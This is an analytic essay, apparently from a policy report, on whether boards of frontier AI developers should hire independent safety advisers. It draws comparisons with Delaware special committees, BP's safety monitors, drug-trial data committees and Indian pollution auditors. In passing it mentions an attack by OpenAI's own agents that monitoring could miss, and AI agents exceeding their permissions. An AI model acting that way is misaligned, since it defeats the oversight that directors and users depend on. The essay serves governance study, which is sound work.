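In a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group, Delaware's judges extended the M&F Worldwide test from buyouts to all deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Open Casebook describes this ruling as one of several that alarmed businesses and their lawyers and led the state legislature to act. Some companies were considering moving their legal home elsewhere, and many observers saw the new law as an attempt to win them back, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

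Delaware's Senate Bill 21 took effect in March 2025. For most deals with a controlling shareholder, approval by either a committee or a majority of the other shareholders is now enough to protect the deal. Buyouts that take a company private still need both, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. If the parties meet the conditions, shareholders who sue for breach of duty cannot win damages or have the deal stopped. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*.

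A committee must have at least two directors whom the board considers disinterested, according to a checklist from the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The board must expressly empower the committee to negotiate and reject the deal, and the committee must know the material facts. Unlike the M&F Worldwide test, the statute does not list free choice of advisers as a separate condition. It does require the committee to act in good faith and without gross negligence, which might be hard to show if the committee used the controlling shareholder's banker. Boards still have good reasons to let committees choose their own advisers, but the explicit requirement in M&F Worldwide now matters mainly for deals outside the statute's protection.

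### Do committees with their own advisers get better terms?

Court cases are a poor guide to how often advisers help, because shareholders mostly sue over deals that look bad. Studies that cover more deals give a broader but still incomplete picture.

A 2001 Delaware ruling made it easier for controlling shareholders to avoid strict court review of a buyout by offering to buy shares directly from investors. In *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* (2007), Guhan Subramanian of Harvard found that the other shareholders gained less from these direct offers than from negotiated mergers, in which a committee had more power to block the deal. This suggests that a veto is valuable, but controlling shareholders choose the route, and those who plan to offer less may prefer the one with fewer obstacles.

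Fernán Restrepo's *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions* (2021) compared buyouts before and after the M&F Worldwide decision. Controlling shareholders then became much more likely to promise both a committee and a shareholder vote, but he found no significant change in the premium they paid over the market price. The extra protection may have added little to what committees could already achieve.

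Neither study isolates the effect of a committee's own advisers. That would be hard, because nearly every serious committee hires a banker and a lawyer, leaving few for comparison. The evidence that independent advisers improve the terms of a deal therefore comes mostly from individual cases. In one case that points the other way, the Southern Peru committee had excellent advisers but overpaid by more than a billion dollars.

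### Mutual funds and their lawyers

A special committee disbands when the deal is done, whereas the board of an AI company has to judge one model after another. The directors of US mutual funds are in a position more like that of an AI company's board. A management firm usually sets up a fund, chooses its investments and supplies its staff, so the fund's directors rely on the firm they supervise for information. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the independent directors must vote regularly, usually every year, on whether to renew the firm's contract. They must request the information they need to judge its terms, and the firm must provide it.

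Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission added in 2001, most funds' independent directors do not have to hire a lawyer, but any lawyer they hire must be independent of the management firm. The directors themselves decide at least once a year whether the lawyer is independent, after considering any work the lawyer has done for the firm in the past two years. A small amount of work is acceptable if it is unlikely to affect the lawyer's judgement. In 2004 the Commission also required these funds to authorise their independent directors to hire employees, advisers and experts.

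This is close to the expert staff that Arthur Goldberg wanted for directors in 1972, and an AI company could copy most of it into a safety committee's charter. The yearly check would suit machine learning, where so many experts have worked with a developer that a complete ban on past ties would exclude much of the field. The information duties would also help, because managers could no longer excuse leaving out a rising score by saying that nobody had asked for it.

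The fund rules show that thousands of boards can operate with independent lawyers at a bearable cost. They are weaker evidence that such lawyers make boards tougher, because fund directors very rarely replace the management firm. Fund lawyers also advise mainly on duties and procedure, such as which questions directors are legally expected to ask. A director who wants to know whether a portfolio is too risky needs a different expert.

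### The review of Sam Altman's dismissal

The best-known work by independent counsel at an AI company is the law firm WilmerHale's review of OpenAI's November 2023 leadership crisis. Two directors, Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, oversaw the review. Both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back as chief executive.

In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including executives and members of the old board. They concluded that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, and found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board said it had full confidence in him and reinstated him as a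 director.

OpenAI published only a short summary of the review. That May, the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley complained in *The Economist* that the company had given few specifics to justify the conclusion and had not shown the report to employees, the press or the public. Outsiders can't tell what evidence the lawyers had about the board's complaints of dishonesty, or how they weighed it. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for withholding the report, since witnesses speak more freely in private and a company can lose legal privilege by publishing. But the directors who commissioned the review also decided how much of it the public would see, and its findings supported the chief executive they had already chosen to work with.

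The review's finding about what prompted the dismissal concerns the old directors' motives and does not establish whether OpenAI's safety processes worked. Lawyers are well suited to finding out who told the board what and when, but they would have needed a technical expert to find out whether the company had tested its models properly.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Special committees help directors with a clear conflict, in which one side wants a high price and the other a low one. When a company considers releasing a model, there is no opposing party. Managers may want the release, and the directors and shareholders often stand to gain from it too. The OpenAI Foundation, whose committee can stop a release, owns 26 per cent of the company, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not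 to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A safety adviser may therefore work for directors who would rather not hear bad news, unlike a special committee's advisers, whose directors want a better price.

A deal also has a price that someone can later check. The Southern Peru judge could calculate the loss by comparing the market value of the shares with his estimate of Minera's worth. But if an adviser warns of a 2 per cent chance of disaster and the release goes smoothly, nobody can tell whether the adviser was wrong or the company was lucky. Directors who never learn which of their experts was right will find it hard to choose better ones.

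An AI developer's board also has less time than these committees did. The Southern Peru committee worked for eight months and the M&F Worldwide committee for about three, each on one decision. A board that faces a new model every few weeks can't interview four firms each time, so it would have to choose an adviser in advance and keep them.

Perhaps the most important difference is the threat of a lawsuit. The investors who challenged the M&F Worldwide deal received more than 100,000 pages of documents and questioned every member of the committee under oath. In the Southern Peru case, lawyers found Goldman spreadsheets that appeared to value Minera at only $1.25 billion around the time Goldman called the deal fair, a figure its final presentation had left out. Bankers and directors who know that a judge may read their files have a strong reason to be careful, but an AI board's adviser would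 seldom face that scrutiny.

Under the 2025 statute, a decision to release a model would not need a special committee, because it is an ordinary business decision and no founder is on the other side. A deal between Anthropic and its seven founders might need one, because the founders together hold a majority of the votes and, as Faegre Drinker (2026) outlines, shareholders who act together can count as controlling under the statute.

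### When directors fail to watch for danger

Delaware law partly fills this gap with a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for many years courts usually dismissed these claims before trial.

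*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject and did not require managers to report on it. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on its operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had to make an effort to monitor it themselves.

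The Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, reached a similar conclusion about Boeing in 2021. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors did not regularly discuss it. Managers sometimes told them about safety, but chose when to raise it and what to include. The judge did not accept these occasional reports as a board-level system for monitoring safety, and also allowed a claim that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

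Model safety is surely as critical to a frontier AI developer as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. These rulings also give directors less reason to avoid independent advice. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on management's reports, but under *Marchand*, a board that hears about safety only when managers choose to mention it may have no reporting system.

The standard is still low. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees that receive reports, so their directors have probably satisfied the first part of the duty. A court would not normally ask whether those reports were any good, or whether somebody independent had interpreted them. Both rulings also came before trial, when judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so neither found that the directors had done wrong.

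Oversight claims also arise only after harm, and they belong to the company. Shareholders sue on its behalf to recover its losses, such as fines, recall costs and lost sales. People injured by a model would need a different claim. Members of OpenAI's safety committee are even harder to sue, because the committee belongs to a nonprofit with no shareholders, so a state attorney general would probably have to bring the case.

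An adviser's report could matter most under the second part of the duty. If an expert reports that the company's monitoring misses some training runs and the directors do nothing, shareholders can use the report to show what the directors knew. If the directors order a repair and check that it works, the report helps to show their good faith. OpenAI's directors have known since July 2026 that the company's monitoring could miss a major attack by its own agents. If a similar attack happened, a court could treat the first one as a warning and ask what the directors had done about it.

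## Have boards in other hazardous fields hired technical experts of their own?

The board of the oil company BP has twice hired an engineer of its own, first to monitor safety at its US refineries after an explosion in 2005, and then to monitor changes to its drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. Drug companies also use outside experts in large clinical trials, and let them see results that the company's managers may not see until the trial ends.

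### What BP's directors had not been told

On 23 March 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with flammable liquid while workers were restarting it. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring at least 170. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, fined BP more than $21 million, its largest penalty at the time.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel with experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear energy. BP's chief executive appointed the 11 members, with former secretary of state James Baker as chair, and judged whether each was independent. Selection by a chief executive can produce a friendly panel, but only a majority of this panel could remove a member, and its report criticised both management and the board.

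*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) found that BP had judged the risk of a major accident mainly by its injury rate. Falls and vehicle accidents had become rarer, and BP took this as evidence that its refineries were safe. But explosions have different causes, such as corroded pipes and faulty alarms. Similarly, if a chatbot gave fewer harmful answers each month, an AI company's board could wrongly conclude that the company had its most dangerous capabilities under control.

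Managers also combined the refineries' separate figures before they reached the head of the refining business, so the average could hide one refinery's poor results. The directors monitored safety, but they relied on what management presented to them. The panel found "a substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

BP already had internal auditors, but they mainly checked that legally required systems existed, not whether those systems prevented accidents. The same faults came up in one audit after another. An AI company that relies on internal audit alone could have the same problem.

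### The first expert and the refineries

The panel recommended that BP's board engage an independent monitor for at least five years to report to it annually on whether BP was carrying out the panel's recommendations. It said BP should give the monitor technical support and access to experts, and the board should develop a process for ensuring the monitor's independence and publish the reports. The panel also advised the board to work out what expertise it needed "to be able to challenge the process safety performance as reported to it" by management. Much the same reasoning supports technical advisers for the boards of AI developers.

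BP agreed to adopt all the recommendations, according to The Independent, and appointed Duane Wilson, a retired vice-president of the oil company ConocoPhillips. He would report to the chairman of the board's safety committee, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems*.

Wilson had been a member of the Baker panel, so he knew the refineries and what each recommendation meant, and needed little time to learn the job. But because he was checking progress on recommendations he had helped write, he was not the best person to notice anything important they had missed.

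### Was drilling part of his job?

On 20 April 2010, during Wilson's term, BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded. Eleven workers died, and about 206 million gallons of oil escaped. Federal investigators found several causes but put most of the blame on BP, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011).

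BP's board had an independent safety expert, Wilson, when the disaster happened, but drilling was outside his remit, so the disaster is little evidence of whether his advice was good. The panel's charter covered BP's five US refineries, and his task was to follow up the panel's recommendations for them. BP confirmed in its annual report for 2013 that he had previously focused on US refineries.

The panel had found that BP's leaders relied on the wrong measure and did not always follow problems through to a solution. Either weakness could exist outside refineries, so the directors could have asked an expert to look for them in drilling too. Instead, the board based the monitor's remit on the last accident. An AI company's board could make the same mistake after an attack like the one on Hugging Face if it hired a security expert to examine test environments but had nobody independent look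 at the biology evaluations. A clause that lets the adviser raise any serious danger with the directors, even one outside the remit, would reduce this risk at almost no cost.

### The second expert

After the disaster, BP's head of safety, Mark Bly, led an internal investigation that identified eight failures. He later told a National Academy of Engineering committee that his team had lacked physical evidence and interviews with employees of the other companies involved, according to Claims Journal (2010). BP's board hired another independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to check whether the company was carrying out the recommendations in Bly's report. An expert who works from an existing list, as Sandlin and Wilson did, can show that BP has made a promised change but may never be asked whether the investigators overlooked a cause.

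In 2013 Sandlin and Wilson each reported twice to the board's safety committee and gave it detailed reports that covered his visits to BP's operations. The chief executive attended all seven of the committee's meetings that year, but the directors ended each one with a private session without executives. They could also take any other independent advice they wanted.

The committee also had some influence over executives' pay. Part of their bonuses was in shares that they would receive only if BP's safety and environmental record held up over three years, and the directors who set pay consulted the safety committee on whether it had. The experts' findings could therefore reduce an executive's pay, even though the experts had no power over the executives.

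By then Wilson's role had changed to working with refining managers around the world, advising them on safety while also reporting on them to the directors. Managers probably welcomed his help, and he must have learned a good deal from them. But if a manager followed his advice and it failed, Wilson would have had to tell the committee about a mistake that was partly his own.

### Did the experts make BP safer?

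There is little evidence on whether the experts helped. The committee's chairman thanked both men for "valuable insights and advice", and BP reported significantly fewer serious process accidents and leaks in 2013, but both statements come from the company itself. BP had also changed its standards, its managers' pay and its inspections, and had sold many of its operations. A smaller company would probably have fewer accidents even if its remaining sites were no safer.

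After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with experience of refineries and process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks). BP responded by adding several directors with relevant backgrounds and using an independent expert to advise the safety committee. In 2016, the agency's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* accepted these and other steps as an alternative that appeared to meet the purpose of the request. The agency relied on what BP had submitted, so its approval is weak evidence that the refineries had become safer. It does suggest that accident investigators saw expert directors and an outside adviser as working together. Frank Bowman, a director who joined the safety committee in November 2010, had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and sat on the Baker panel.

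### Drug trials and the data the company can't see

A typical large drug trial randomly gives some patients the new drug and others a placebo or the usual treatment. The patients, their doctors and the company do not know who is in which group, because knowing could affect how they behave and judge the results. But if the drug is killing people, somebody has to notice before the trial ends. Many companies give this job to a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and at least one statistician.

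In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on how such a committee can work. Before it looks at any results, the committee agrees on a charter that covers its duties, its meetings and the statistical rules for stopping the trial. During the trial, a statistician matches the results to the two groups and prepares the tables. The FDA advises that the statistician come from outside the company, particularly in trials meant to settle whether a drug works.

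Each meeting usually has two parts. Company staff and the trial's lead doctors can attend the open session, which deals with matters such as recruitment and missing data. They leave before the closed session, in which the committee members and the statistician compare deaths, side effects and benefits in the two groups. The committee then recommends that the company continue, change or stop the trial, normally without revealing the figures. The company makes the final decision, but the FDA wants to be told about any recommendation that concerns safety.

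Stopping rules have to allow for chance. If a committee checks a useless drug five times, and each time declares a real difference when a result that large had only a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. The common O'Brien-Fleming rule, named after two statisticians, keeps the total at 5 per cent by requiring much stronger evidence early on. With five checks, the probability of the result arising by chance must be below about 0.0005 per cent at the first check, 0.8 per cent at the third and 4 per cent at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence when the drug seems to be doing harm.

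AI developers who repeat a test have the opposite problem, because they may be looking for a reassuring result. If a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold on each independent run, the chance that at least one of five runs looks safe is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. An adviser could ask the testers to state beforehand how many runs they will do and how they will combine the results.

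### How Pfizer lost its heart drug

In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on torcetrapib, and on 30 November its chief executive was still promoting it to investors as one of the most important new medicines of its time.

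Two days later Pfizer stopped the trial on the recommendation of its monitoring committee. In the torcetrapib group, 82 patients had died, compared with 51 in the other. If the drug had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would have occurred in fewer than one in a hundred trials.

Managers who saw only the combined figure of 133 deaths among 15,000 seriously ill people would have had little reason for alarm. The committee could see the danger because it had the figures for each group. In this case the outside experts had better information than management, whereas a board adviser at an AI company would usually start with less information than management.

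Pfizer's quick decision does not show that companies generally follow their advisers' advice. Continuing would have meant giving patients a drug that the company's own experts thought was killing them, and the FDA would have known. An AI company that ignored a private warning to its board would face much less pressure, especially if the danger was uncertain.

AI developers could copy part of the arrangement. An outside statistician could hold back some of the questions in a biology test, score the model's answers and send the result to the directors and management at the same time. The testers would then be unable to tune the model to those questions or choose which score to report. But they could not stay ignorant of the model's abilities for long, because they need to understand them to build safeguards against them.

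### What the schemes share

| Feature | BP's experts | Data monitoring committees |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears from them | The board's safety committee | The company running the trial, not necessarily its directors |
| Remit | A list of recommendations for one part of the business | One trial or a group of related trials |
| Access | Site visits, technical support and expert help | Results for each group, which management does not see |
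| Follow-up | Repeated reports on unfinished recommendations | A recommendation after each review of the data |

Reporting directly to the people in charge is useful but not sufficient. Baker and colleagues note that NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reports directly to the head of the agency and to Congress. The panel already existed when NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Access to data matters at least as much, and the torcetrapib trial is the clearest example.

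Tracking recommendations until someone carries them out addresses a failing the panel found at BP, which corrected many faults promptly but sometimes failed to finish repairing others. The panel wanted managers and auditors to agree on deadlines, senior executives to hear when anyone missed one, and people from outside the refinery to check the repair. An AI adviser who warned that monitoring missed some training runs could use the same method. Otherwise, the directors might hear that a repair was under way and never ask about it again.

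### What AI lacks

An engineer who inspects a refinery can compare it with established standards for valves, alarms and inspection intervals. A second engineer can use the same standards to check the first one's work, though they don't guarantee an honest verdict, as the 2019 collapse of Brazil's certified Brumadinho dam showed. AI advisers have no comparable standard for how hard testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability.

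AI companies also have no agreed equivalent of a trial's stopping rule. A drug trial's committee counts deaths, which everyone agrees beforehand are important. An AI company's thresholds may depend on vague words like "dramatic", and crossing one often leads to more safeguards rather than a halt. Directors could still adopt a rule for their own company, such as not releasing a model while the plausible range of its biology score extends past the threshold.

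Refineries also have accidents often enough to learn from them. The Baker panel proposed an index that adds up fires, explosions, dangerous leaks and injuries, counting each death as ten points, and divides the total by the hours worked. The index is expressed in points per 200,000 hours, about a year's work by 100 people. In the panel's example, a plant's 400 workers work 800,000 hours in a year and the plant has 32 points, so its index is 32 ÷ 800,000 × 200,000 = 8. A director can use the index to compare two refineries of different sizes or see that one is getting worse.

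In 2007 the refining industry still had no agreed set of measures for the risk of a major accident, and the panel offered its index as a temporary solution. It wanted BP to adopt a reasonable set of measures within six months and to review them at least every two years.

An AI board could likewise start with an imperfect count, such as the number of times per million hours of operation that an AI agent exceeded its permissions. The adviser would have to interpret a falling count carefully, because it might mean the company had become worse at noticing these incidents. The Baker panel suspected that BP's refineries were failing to report many accidents and near misses, and OpenAI's count for July 2026 would have omitted the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told OpenAI about it.

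## Would advisers stay independent of the company that pays them?

The directors would hire a board adviser, but the company would pay the fees. This creates a risk of capture, in which the adviser gradually comes to favour the company, usually without a bribe. An adviser who wants to stay on good terms with the company may call a gap in a biology test "minor" rather than "serious". Experts often disagree about such gaps, so it would be hard to prove that the milder word was wrong.

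When the board hires the adviser, management loses its most direct means of influence, which is choosing the adviser. This does much less to reduce the influence of an adviser's hopes for other work or a future job, or of beliefs the adviser shares with the company's scientists.

### Getting hired, and hired again

Management can influence the choice of adviser without drawing up the shortlist, because a right to reject candidates gives it almost as much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases gets to approve each member of the outside teams that assess it, so it could reject a researcher it found inconvenient. Even if a committee of directors runs the search alone, members with few contacts in machine learning may ask the company's chief scientist for names, which would again give management influence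 over the choice.

If management decides whether to renew an adviser's contract, a blunt report can cost the adviser money. To use invented figures, if an adviser earns $600,000 a year and the report lowers the chance of another year's contract from 90 to 60 per cent, the expected loss is $180,000. Management's annoyance matters less when only the directors can renew the contract, but a board that wants releases to go ahead may also tire of an adviser who keeps recommending delay.

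The prospect of other work from the company can matter more to an adviser than having its contract renewed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Nothing suggests that this relationship has affected Accenture's findings. But a firm in that position could lose more money by falling out with its client than it earns from the assessment. Having the board hire the adviser would not remove this pressure unless the contract also barred the adviser's firm from selling the company anything else.

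### Shares, job offers and takeovers

If an adviser held $2 million of the company's shares, a 5 per cent fall after a delayed release would cost them $100,000. The directors can ask about shares and forbid them, but it is harder to stop an adviser from hoping for a job there. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, has written that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. A job at the company could therefore be worth more to an adviser than the whole advisory contract.

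People who hope to be hired later by the other side are not always lenient toward it. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), some of whom later joined firms that defend clients against it. Overall, the evidence suggested that the prospect of such a job made lawyers pursue their cases more aggressively, probably because a tough record showed employers their skill. The results were less reassuring for lawyers based in Washington. An AI company might likewise want to hire an expert who found a flaw that its own testers had missed.

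The company could also buy the adviser's whole firm. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but few evaluators will ever have to choose between an offer that large and their independence. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

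### A small profession

Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR an estimate of only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who worked in nuclear safety before he helped the British government with AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. METR, for example, has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with people at those companies. If OpenAI's own committee hired METR, Paul Christiano would oversee an organisation that began as a team inside the research centre he founded.

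Friends may be reluctant to accuse each other of careless work, but a friendship is easier to notice than a belief shared across a field. An adviser who shares a mistaken belief with the rest of the field, as Tremont's consultant apparently did about pigment prices, gains nothing from it and has no conflict of interest to declare.

Shared beliefs can also work against the company, since many evaluators took up the work because they feared what AI might do. Outsiders may still distrust these evaluators. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that people on the left who distrusted AI companies had long seen AI safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe. A board could instead choose someone from outside the field, such as a statistician who has sat on drug-trial committees. That person would share fewer of the field's assumptions but would need months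 to learn how the tests work.

### Dependence on managers for data

Even an adviser with no ties to the company can reach the wrong conclusion if management controls the evidence. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx also stressed interviewing employees, because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

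Employees may be afraid to help an adviser. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. If that fear is widespread, an adviser will mostly hear the official account, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

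Being hired by the board would help an adviser stay independent, because directors can order the company to provide what an outside evaluator has to negotiate for. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra but got four. Under evaluators' own voluntary standard, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A board committee that can delay a release could give its adviser the full 20 days, but the adviser would still rely on employees to say which records exist.

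### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an inspector comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions and send the readings to the regulator. IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* explains that a plant could drop its auditor after a year.

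In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly moved about half of the 473 audit-eligible plants in two industrial regions to a reformed system for two years.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 240 | 233 |
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
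| Payment | From the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a flat fee |
| Checks on readings | Not part of the system | Repeat visits for a random 20 per cent of audits |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Reports that falsely showed a plant within the limit | 29 per cent | About 6 per cent |

Independent engineers checked the auditors' readings by visiting a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeating the measurements with the same technology. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but the true figure was 59 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. The auditors also reported readings just below the limit for nearly three-quarters of plants, when only 19 per cent were actually in that range.

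The reforms made false reports of compliance about 80 per cent less likely. Average pollution at the reformed plants fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so their incentives explain the dishonesty better than their character does.

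The experiment cannot show which reform mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. A board that hires its own adviser would copy only part of the package. Gujarat's plants lost all control over the choice of auditor, whereas an AI company's directors are part of the company and may want a model released as much as its managers do. Repeating a pollution reading is also much easier than checking an opinion about whether testers tried hard enough. Plants also had a reason to clean up, because the regulator could punish them once it had accurate figures.

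The usual fee in Gujarat averaged 24,000 rupees, although a full audit cost about 40,000, so J-PAL suspects that many auditors skipped tests. A board that pays an adviser for two days when the work takes two weeks should expect similar shortcuts. An adviser could also check several years of evaluations for a pattern like the suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit in Gujarat. If a company's models keep scoring just under its thresholds, somebody should find out why.

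### Pay consultants who worked for the board

Consultants who advise on chief executives' pay have a conflict of interest similar to a safety adviser's. They may recommend a generous package because the executives who benefit can buy other services from the same firm. In 2007 a committee of the US House of Representatives found that, among the country's 250 largest companies, median pay for chief executives was 67 per cent higher where consultants had the largest conflicts than where they had none. But the comparison was crude, since a complex company may both pay its chief executive more and buy more consulting.

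Studies that accounted for such differences disagree. *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants* (Murphy and Sandino, 2010) still found higher pay where the consultant also sold the company other services. *The incentives of compensation consultants and CEO pay* (Cadman, Carter and Hillegeist, 2010) examined 755 large US companies and found no widespread evidence that pay was higher where consultants had greater conflicts of interest.

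Murphy and Sandino also found, unexpectedly, that executive pay in US companies was higher when the consultant worked for the board than when the consultant worked for management. The board's consultants may have raised pay, or directors who already planned an expensive package may have hired their own consultant to help defend it. Either way, a consultant who reports to the directors will not necessarily restrain the pay of an executive they want to reward, just as the Southern Peru committee's advisers did not stop a bad deal. Directors could also use a safety adviser to defend a release they had already planned.

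### The dam that inspectors certified

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The dam's owner, the mining company Vale, had hired engineers from the Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, and they had certified the dam as stable four months before the collapse.

Engineers judge a dam by its safety factor, the strength of the structure divided by the forces acting on it. A dam with a safety factor of 1.0 is on the verge of failure. Experts whom Vale had consulted recommended a minimum of 1.3 for this kind of collapse. According to the SEC's 2022 lawsuit against Vale, an engineering firm calculated about 1.06 for Vale's dam, and Vale then replaced that firm with TÜV SÜD. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 but still signed a declaration that the dam was stable.

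One of them, Makoto Namba, told colleagues in a May 2018 email that the dam would probably miss the minimum, and that Vale would then, as always, push them against the wall and ask whether they would sign. Brazilian prosecutors alleged that TÜV SÜD gave in partly to protect its other business with Vale. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

Namba needed a client who would accept "no". He already had the data and understood what they meant, so better access or more expertise would not have helped him. If the board had hired the inspectors, he could have taken his doubts to people who did not run the dam. Vale's directors could also have learned a great deal, at almost no cost, from an exit interview with the firm that TÜV SÜD replaced. An AI board should likewise interview any adviser or evaluator who leaves after giving bad news.

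### Evaluators who take no payment

METR avoids some of these pressures by refusing money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. In an earlier post, elizabethbarnes was open to donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as they supplied less than half of METR's funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies.

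METR still relies on AI companies for access to unreleased models and for a significant amount of free computing, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. It has acknowledged that this encourages it to keep relations cordial. OpenAI also required that its communications and legal teams review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the post drew on confidential information. METR did publish some unflattering findings about the model, but readers cannot tell whether it would have written anything differently without the approval requirement.

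It is also unclear whether donations can pay for all the assessments that AI companies now promise. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable way to support themselves. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. A board adviser could not easily rely on donations, as METR does, because few donors would want to pay for private advice to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

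### Remedies and their costs

If the directors' committee alone appoints and dismisses the adviser, management can still report misconduct by the adviser, such as a leak. The main drawback is the time this takes the directors. They may also choose badly without technical help, so they could ask two or three scientists from outside the company to review the shortlist.

A single fixed term of, say, three years would remove the hope of renewal. This only works if the committee cannot dismiss the adviser early without giving a serious reason in writing. The company would lose an experienced adviser every three years. To soften that loss, the next adviser could start six months before the last one leaves, which would cost an extra half-year of fees.

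Banning advisers from owning shares in the company is simple and fairly cheap, though an adviser who used to work there would have to sell theirs and might want compensation for the tax. Advisers would give up much more under a ban on later employment. An adviser who serves for three years and then waits two more spends five years away from the best-paid employers in the field, which could make it harder to recruit good experts, who are already scarce. The company could pay part of the adviser's salary during the wait. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, since someone who has just left a company may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues. The study of SEC lawyers suggests keeping the wait short, because wanting a later job in industry can also make people thorough.

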